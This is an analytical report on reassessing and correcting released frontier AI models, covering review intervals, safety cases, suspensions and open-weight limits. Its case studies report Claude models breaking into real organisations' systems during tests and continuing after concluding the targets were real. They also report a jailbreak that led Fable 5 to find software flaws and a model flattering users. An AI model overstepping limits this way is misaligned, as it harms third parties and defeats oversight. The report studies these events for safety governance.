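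Google DeepMind comes nearest to this position. It sets alert thresholds below the levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level too. The margin is therefore meant to last until the next tests, but may not last for a model's whole life. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the company refers to a "safety buffer" without describing it or explaining how it determines the frequency of tests. Google DeepMind promises further assessments of improved versions of a model only until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

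A margin protects against unnoticed changes as long as they are smaller than the margin. The developer may not find out about a larger change, because it has no plan to repeat the assessment.

A wide margin also means holding back models that would have been safe. In the earlier example, the developer would consider a time horizon of 8 hours on hacking tasks dangerous. To allow for a sevenfold gain, as large as the one AISI measured from bigger token budgets, it could release only models with a measured horizon below about 70 minutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers asking testers to put in more effort than any attacker would, but says this is probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is right.

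### Do developers notice the changes that matter?

Supporters of fixed expiry dates and supporters of reopening assessments when something changes disagree mainly about whether developers will notice relevant changes promptly. If developers noticed every such change immediately, scheduled reviews would be useful only for finding mistakes in the original assessment.

Some changes are easy to notice. XBOW advertised that it had doubled GPT-5's hacking performance, OpenClaw was in the news within weeks, and AISI published its results on larger token budgets. Other changes can go unnoticed even by the company best placed to see them, as with the gap in Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons. Criminals who find a way around a model's safeguards also have little reason to report it.

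Nobody has good figures for how long developers take to notice a rising risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that a developer can notice one and respond within a month, but describes that figure as arbitrary.

Developers also have a reason to overlook changes. A developer usually decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to reopen an assessment, and it pays for the work if it reopens one. A fixed deadline, such as six months, requires no such judgment. The developer could still do the work badly, but it couldn't put it off by deciding that nothing important had happened.

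### How long should the interval be?

Charnock and colleagues say the time between reviews should depend on how quickly the systems change and how much the reviews cost. A simple model can combine these with the harm from relying on an assessment that is no longer valid. Stock managers use the same mathematics to decide how often to reorder goods.

Suppose a developer reassesses a model every T months, at a cost of c each time, which comes to c/T a month. Changes make the assessment invalid at an average rate of λ a month, so an interval contains λT of them on average. Each is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, and therefore goes undetected for T/2 months on average. If each undetected month costs L, the harm per interval is λT × T/2 × L, or λLT/2 a month. The total monthly cost is

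c/T + λLT/2.

A longer interval saves money on reassessments but lets problems go undetected for longer. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λL)).

As an illustration with invented figures, let c be $0.5 million, λ be 0.05 (one invalidating change every 20 months on average) and L be $2 million. The best interval, √(2c/λL), is then √10, or about 3.2 months. If triggers catch three quarters of the changes immediately, the scheduled reviews only have to find the rest, so the effective λ falls to 0.0125 and the best interval doubles to about 6.3 months. If triggers catch 90%, the best interval is 10 months.

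The table applies these figures to a model that stays on sale for 18 months. It assumes that triggers catch three quarters of the changes and includes the cost of the reassessments those triggers prompt.

| Policy | Reassessments ($m) | Undetected problems ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reassessment | 0 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Every 3.2 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Triggers only | 0.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
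| Triggers, and every 6.3 months | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

(Without scheduled reviews, a second change may hit an assessment that is already invalid, and the simple formula would count the same month twice. The rows for no reassessment and for triggers only therefore use the expected time spent invalid, 18 − (1 − e^(−18λ))/λ.)

Adding triggers to a calendar saves about $2.5 million over the 18 months, so it is worth doing if monitoring costs less than about $140,000 a month. Adding a calendar to triggers saves about $0.9 million, depending on how much the triggers miss. If triggers catch a share q of the changes, the missed ones cost about 16.2 × (1 − q) million dollars over 18 months. A single review halfway through would halve that cost for $0.5 million, so it would be worth doing unless the triggers caught at least 94% of the changes. Few developers could claim to catch that many, because so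 many changes happen out of their sight.

The model assumes that changes arrive at a constant rate, that every reassessment finds the problem, and that the developer fixes it at once. All three assumptions are optimistic or at least too simple. L is the hardest number to estimate, particularly if most of the expected harm comes from a rare catastrophe. But because the formula takes a square root, a fourfold error in c, λ or L only doubles or halves T, and an interval twice as long as the best one raises the monthly cost by just 25%.

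Who bears the harm matters more, because most of it would fall on people other than the developer. A developer that expected to bear only 1% of the harm would calculate that the best interval between assessments is about 32 months, which is longer than nearly all API models stay available. This is an argument for letting someone else set the longest permitted interval.

Reviews also take time. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's argument, and each spent about a day a week on it for three months. That is about four months of one person's work to cover one kind of risk from one model. At that pace, a developer on a 3.2-month schedule would have about a week between one review and the next.

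### Nuclear plants, pesticides and medicines

Regulators in older industries already re-examine products that have changed little or not at all.

The EU's 2014 directive on nuclear safety requires operators to reassess each plant at least every ten years. Part of every review concerns ageing, because plants wear out, but operators must also consider new research and newer international standards. In 2021 France's regulator used such a review to set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years. The operator, EDF, had to go beyond the original designs by adding ways to cool and contain a molten core. The United States relies more on permanent supervision, with at least two resident inspectors at every plant, according to Charnock and colleagues.

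An operator can rebuild part of a nuclear plant, but a developer can't alter the copies of a model that people have downloaded. Nuclear engineers can also specify the ways a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes this as the crucial difference, because nobody can do the same for general-purpose AI.

Pesticides are a closer match, since the chemical stays the same. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each registered pesticide at least every 15 years. One was DCPA, a weedkiller first sold in the late 1950s. In 2013, as part of its review, the EPA asked the manufacturer for more than 20 studies, including one on the thyroid glands of fetuses. The manufacturer delivered the thyroid study in 2022. In August 2024 the EPA suspended DCPA in an emergency order because of the danger to unborn babies.

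The scheduled review revealed a harm that earlier tests had not covered, but DCPA stayed on the market for eleven years after the EPA asked for the data. The EPA was also late in reviewing many other pesticides, and Congress moved the deadline for the first round of reviews from October 2022 to October 2026. A 15-year cycle would be far too long for AI models, because attackers actively look for ways to make a model more dangerous, which doesn't happen with weedkillers.

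The EU's rules for medicines combine fixed dates with constant monitoring. Under a 2004 regulation, a new authorisation lasts five years. Regulators then weigh the benefits and risks again and usually make the authorisation permanent. Companies also submit safety reports, by default every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In 2023 the European Commission proposed dropping the five-year renewal for most medicines as part of a plan to cut paperwork.

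Renewal has had more effect on conditional authorisations, which the EU grants before the evidence is complete and companies have to renew every year. In March 2025 the Commission refused to renew one for Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because later trials had not confirmed that it worked. A frontier AI model resembles a conditionally authorised drug more than an established one, since testers have had little time with it and some of the methods that will bring out its full capabilities don't exist yet.

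The comparison with medicines doesn't hold for how regulators learn about harm. Doctors and patients report side effects, but criminals don't report that a model helped them. Drug regulators can also wait for cases to accumulate, which would be unacceptable for catastrophic risks from a model.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

If a developer has written down why it considers a model safe, a reviewer can see which part of the reasoning a change affects. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case, the structured argument introduced earlier, into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope is the setting in which the argument holds, including the safety measures in place. If it covers only a chat service, the argument no longer applies once somebody gives the model control of a web browser.

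Many safety cases for AI models stop at the decision to release, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for this. In established safety engineering, a safety case covers a system's whole life.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to keep safety arguments current, using two techniques adapted from work on self-driving cars. The first is to write the argument in a form that software can check against the system's current state. The second is to attach measurable indicators to the argument's claims, so that a reading beyond a set limit shows that a claim may no longer hold. They demonstrated the approach on a template argument about hacking ability. Software does part of the revision and people do the rest. They emphasized that the original argument still has to be correct, especially for the most severe risks.

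In the earlier example, the developer's justification fails if anyone measures a time horizon of more than 4 hours on hacking tasks, so the indicator could be the longest published horizon. Once it passes 4 hours, the software marks the developer's claim about hacking, and every conclusion that depends on it, as unsupported. The claims about biological weapons stay as they were. Staff then have to decide whether the safeguards are enough without the hacking claim. This is much quicker than redoing the whole assessment, but like all triggers, the indicators fail if nobody measures or publishes the result.

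Other proposals add a time limit or an outside check. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument recommend that anyone reviewing a safety case find out how long it is supposed to remain valid, and why. They also think Google DeepMind should have explained what behaviour would invalidate its argument, particularly because the company is working to give its models many of the abilities that the argument relied on them not having. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case holds and to revoke certification if new evidence invalidates it.

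*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates but acknowledges that safety cases are hard to update on a large scale. A system in constant use produces more evidence than people can check, software struggles to revise an argument when the system's behaviour changes, and developers have no common standards for the data. These difficulties are smaller for a frozen model, because its developer mainly has to update the evidence about tools, safeguards and users.

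### Box-ticking, scarce evaluators and unfamiliar replacements

Scheduled reviews can become a formality. Anthropic lengthened its three-month testing schedule partly because the short interval encouraged rushed tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports a similar criticism of safety cases, that they can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. The least useful review would rerun the original tests on an unchanged model and report the same results. A useful rule would have to require something new each time, such as tests with current scaffolds and attacks, and an up-to-date account of who uses the model.

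It also helps if doing nothing has consequences. Under Srivastava's scheme, a claim becomes unresolved when its evidence expires, and a company can't authorise full deployment while a claim about a serious harm is unresolved. Outside reviewers help too, because they have no stake in the earlier conclusion.

Evaluators are scarce, and participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop worried that AI evaluation lacks the resources to keep up with new risks. With the invented figures above, a developer with ten models would need about 38 reassessments a year on a 3.2-month schedule. If triggers caught three quarters of the changes, it would need about 19 scheduled reassessments.

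Not all of these have to be full assessments. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with cheap methods such as multiple-choice tests, because a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one. Evaluators could use such tests to quickly clear a model like GPT-4 of hacking risk and spend their time on stronger models. The paper also suggests weighing the burden against the provider's size and considering how much of it results from the provider's own choices. A large company that chooses to sell ten models at once has a weak claim to leniency. When a company still can't afford every check, Srivastava recommends funding those for the most serious risks first, reserving some capacity for random checks and giving its governance committee a list of the checks it skipped.

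Expiry dates could also lead companies to replace a model that people know well with one they know less about. If reassessing a model costs $0.5 million and withdrawing it costs less, a company will often withdraw it. The replacement will have passed its own assessment but will have no record of use.

This is a serious objection to short intervals, but it is weaker against an interval of about six months, because providers already retire most API models after 12 to 21 months for commercial reasons. A typical model would need one to three reassessments in its life. Companies would also gain little by switching if new models had to meet the same schedule or a stricter one, as medicines do in their first years.

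Much depends on what happens when an assessment expires. If the provider had to switch the model off that day, a late review would cut off every customer. Under a milder approach, suggested by Srivastava's rule for evidence that needs a retest, existing customers could keep using the model until a deadline, but the provider could not add new tools or permissions. But he treats an expired authorisation as no authorisation at all.

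An expiry date would have much less effect on an open-weight model. People could keep running their copies after the assessment expired, and would know only that the developer no longer stood by the assessment.

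## What can be done when a released model fails a new assessment?

The provider of an API model can restrict, suspend or withdraw it without changing the weights, but the developer of an open-weight model can do very little once people have copies. In 2026 Anthropic suspended one model on the day it received a government order. It kept selling another model that had broken into a real company's systems during testing.

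### Filters and limits

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods computer security teams use to respond to attacks. It describes five kinds of correction for a model whose developer controls access: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting what it can do, banning some uses, and shutting it down. The table arranges these roughly from mildest to most severe. It lists filters separately from other limits on features, and suspension separately from permanent withdrawal.

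| Correction | What the provider does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters | Blocks more requests or answers | Stops some harmless work |
| Frequency limits | Caps the number of answers per hour | Slows heavy users |
| Feature limits | Removes a tool or shortens the text the model can take in | Breaks products that need the feature |
| User or use limits | Blocks some accounts or bans high-stakes uses | Cuts off some legitimate customers |
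| Suspension | Switches the model off for now | Everyone loses access, often without knowing for how long |
| Withdrawal | Ends access permanently | Everyone has to move to another model |

These corrections affect different factors in the expected harm, N × p × h. Filters mostly lower p, the share of harmful attempts in which the model gives real help. Limiting who can use the model, and how often, lowers N, the number of attempts. The damage from each success, h, depends on defences elsewhere, and no correction to the model lowers it.

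O'Brien and colleagues give a fictional example in which a company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that somebody is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, except for pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding protections before it raises the limit again. The company had caused the problem by changing the conditions of use, so it could undo most of the damage by changing them back.

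Stronger filters are the least disruptive correction, but they also block more harmless requests. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter stops 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. A stricter setting stops 99 and wrongly blocks 1%, so each day it stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one request can do.

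### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the model. The order was an export control, a rule that limits foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners.

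According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that some less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

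In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak at issue added no marginal risk, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so this account of the reasons comes from the party that disagreed with the order.

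The government had asked for a limit on users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both models off for everybody. A provider can use the milder corrections only if it has already built the means to apply them.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report, and it describes no change to the model itself. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the software tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model, so a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer rather than a refusal.

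A filter that blocks 99% of attempts is less protective if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A provider that closed accounts after ten blocked attempts would limit the chance of a success to about 10% per account. Real attempts with one technique are probably not independent, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. But the effect of repeated attempts explains why providers combine filters with limits on users.

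Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it allows
- how much skill and effort somebody needs to use it
- how easily other people can find it.

A scale like this would help a developer decide in advance which results count as failing a reassessment. Anthropic says it will begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. The scores would need regular updating, because a jailbreak known to only a few researchers becomes easy to find once someone posts it online. The first criterion also has the weakness of any marginal measure, since a jailbreak would score low whenever rival models could do the same things.

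### Notice periods in an emergency

Anthropic ordinarily gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Users of Fable 5 got no notice because Anthropic did not retire the model, but the effect would have been much the same for a customer whose software stopped working on 12 June. Vercel, which resells access to models, told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. The law firm Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model.

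A dangerous model can do harm throughout a notice period. In the earlier illustration, an undetected problem cost $2 million a month. If a known problem cost as much, 60 days' notice would allow about $4 million of harm. But a provider can add a filter or a frequency limit on the first day and still give customers the usual notice before it withdraws the model completely.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare in advance by writing the right to restrict a model into their contracts, agreeing on substitutes with customers, and deciding who has the authority to act. They still expect some reluctance, because a developer that restricts a model can lose money and reputation while less careful rivals keep selling theirs. They suggest that the industry agree on common rules so that a company doesn't lose business by acting first.

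Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few products could have depended on it. Suspending a model that businesses had been building on for a year would disrupt far more products. A developer that finds a problem long after a model's release therefore has more reason to avoid suspending it, even if the danger is the same.

### Claude Opus 4.7 stayed on sale

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. One of the models was Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had been selling since April. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them with access.

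In the tests of Opus 4.7, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, extracting login details and accessing a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In a separate incident, an unreleased research model did stop after reaching the same conclusion.

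Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first found signs of internet access in the records. Over the following month, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved high-risk tests into more secure environments, built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from them, and asked outside testers to adopt similar precautions. It also paused some training of new models.

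Neither post announced any change to the Opus 4.7 that customers use. In early December, Anthropic still listed the model as active, with retirement no sooner than 16 April 2027.

Anthropic had a reasonable case for leaving the model on sale. It had tested the model without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public version, to measure what the model could do unaided. It had released Opus 4.7 with filters that detect and block high-risk hacking requests, and it says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents. Reassessing the model together with its safeguards could therefore have given a much better result than the test did.

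In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. But a month later, it said that operational problems were not the whole explanation and identified two faults in the models themselves: they explained away evidence, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Customers who use Opus 4.7 have the same weights as in the incidents. A filter that looks for hacking may not stop the model from, for example, deleting a customer's files to finish a job.

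Anthropic retested several of its public models on simulated versions of that summer's incidents and compared them with a model it had deliberately trained in environments where cheating was possible. None of the public models behaved as badly. But Anthropic did not name them, and behaving better than a model trained that way is a low standard.

Anthropic could correct the tendency only by training the model further, which would produce a new model with its own name and assessment. It could also have warned customers who give Opus 4.7 wide permissions, or retired the model earlier. Instead, it is relying on later models to behave better. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for this improvement is weak, because it comes from isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

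In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, which the July review had missed. It took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Anthropic found it the least worrying of the four, partly because the model had tried eight times to abandon the task before attacking. But relevant evidence was already in the company's own test records when it published its February Risk Report, which relied mainly on tests of Opus 4.6. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

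### What users lose when a model goes

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the model, and others said they missed its warmth or relied on it for emotional support. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said removing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

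OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. In October 2025 OpenAI had claimed 800 million weekly users, and 0.1% of those would be 800,000 people. The share understates demand, because most ChatGPT users did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. The removal applied only to ChatGPT, and the model stayed available through the API.

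Those who wanted to keep the model argued that it helped them and that losing it caused distress. Their opponents thought users' attachment to it was part of the problem, because a model that flatters people can make them dependent on it. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too agreeable. Families later sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

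Users' attachment to a model should affect how a provider withdraws it, but it doesn't show whether the model is good for them, since people become attached to harmful things as well as helpful ones. If GPT-4o was dangerous mainly to people who depended on it emotionally, those people were also the most likely to suffer from losing it overnight. That is a good reason for a long notice period with help for users, and for stronger safeguards in the meantime, but not for keeping the model indefinitely. Anthropic had an easier choice with Opus 3, which was popular and, in the company's view, well aligned.

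### Corrections to open-weight models

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer of such a model can still delete the weights from its own page, ask hosting sites to remove copies, and ask companies that run the model for others to stop. This would reduce casual use, since many people use hosted versions. It would do little to stop someone determined to misuse the model, who could already have a copy or find one elsewhere.

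Runway, a company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its page on Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies of the model stayed popular there.

A developer can also change the licence, but usually only for future downloads. Some common licences are explicitly irrevocable, including Apache 2.0, under which OpenAI released gpt-oss. Where the developer can end a licence, doing so might lead a manufacturer to stop using the model in new products, but it would not stop somebody using it to write malicious software.

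The developer can release a safer successor and encourage people to switch. Users who want a better model will switch, but people who prefer the old one because somebody has removed its safeguards have no reason to. So only the developer's decision before release can affect every copy.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a developer judges that a model would become dangerous if it performed as well as one trained with M times the compute. Better scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning improve the released model by a factor of g a year, measured as a compute-equivalent gain. After t years the total gain is gᵗ, so the margin runs out when gᵗ = M, or

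t = ln M / ln g.

If g is 3 and the margin is 4-fold, t = ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months. At the same rate, a developer that expects people to use the model for three years needs a 27-fold margin (3³). The table gives the margin needed for other rates and periods.

| Gain per year | 1 year of use | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | How long a 4-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
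| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 24 months |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 | 243 | 15 months |
| 5 times | 5 | 25 | 125 | 3,125 | 10 months |

If the compute behind the most advanced models grew fourfold a year, a 27-fold margin would equal almost two and a half years of growth. A developer that wanted this margin could openly release only models about that far behind the first dangerous one.

The amount of use left when the margin runs out depends on how quickly people abandon the model. A 4-fold margin lasts 15 months. If use halves every six months, 17% of all use would come after that point, compared with 65% if it halves every two years. Misuse may not decline in the same way, because a model that has just become more useful for attacks may attract new misusers while its ordinary users are leaving.

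The rate of 3 is an assumption, and the evidence for any steady rate is weak. Some techniques have had compute-equivalent gains above 5, so one discovery could use up a 4-fold margin at once. But older models often seem to gain less from new methods than newer ones do, and gains from different techniques probably don't multiply.

Suppose instead that the first year brings a threefold gain but progress then slows, with each year adding half as much as the year before on a logarithmic scale. The total gain after three years would be 3^(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 7-fold instead of 27-fold, and it would never exceed 9-fold. A 4-fold margin would still run out after about 18 months. The developer's decision depends heavily on which of these patterns is more accurate, and there are too few three-year measurements on the same weights to tell.

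Before release, a developer can make some of the improvements that others could make later, as OpenAI did when it trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The safety margin then has to cover only improvements that nobody has invented yet.

### Why retest a model that nobody can withdraw?

Testing a model again is useful even if its developer can't recall it, because the people who have to defend against it need to know what it can do. Suppose testers find that a two-year-old open-weight model, with a new scaffold, can turn published security fixes into working attacks within a day. Software companies can then shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on customers' devices. Operators can disconnect systems they can't update quickly from the public internet. Companies that have built the model into products can replace it or reduce its permissions.

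These responses lower h, the damage from each success, which no correction to the model would do. They also help against other models with the same ability, including ones their developers haven't tested.

Retesting would also provide the yearly rate of gain, which the margin calculation lacks. If the old model had gained 4-fold in two years, the rate would be 2-fold per year, and a new model meant for three years of use would need an 8-fold margin instead of 27-fold. A developer that never retests its open-weight models has to guess this rate every time it releases one.

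Attackers could also learn from published results which old model to use and how. Testers can reduce this danger by giving defenders the details first and publishing only the general finding until defences are ready, as security researchers often do with software flaws. This depends on defenders acting quickly, but software maintainers already leave many reported flaws unfixed for months. It also works better for hacking than for biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to prepare than software fixes.
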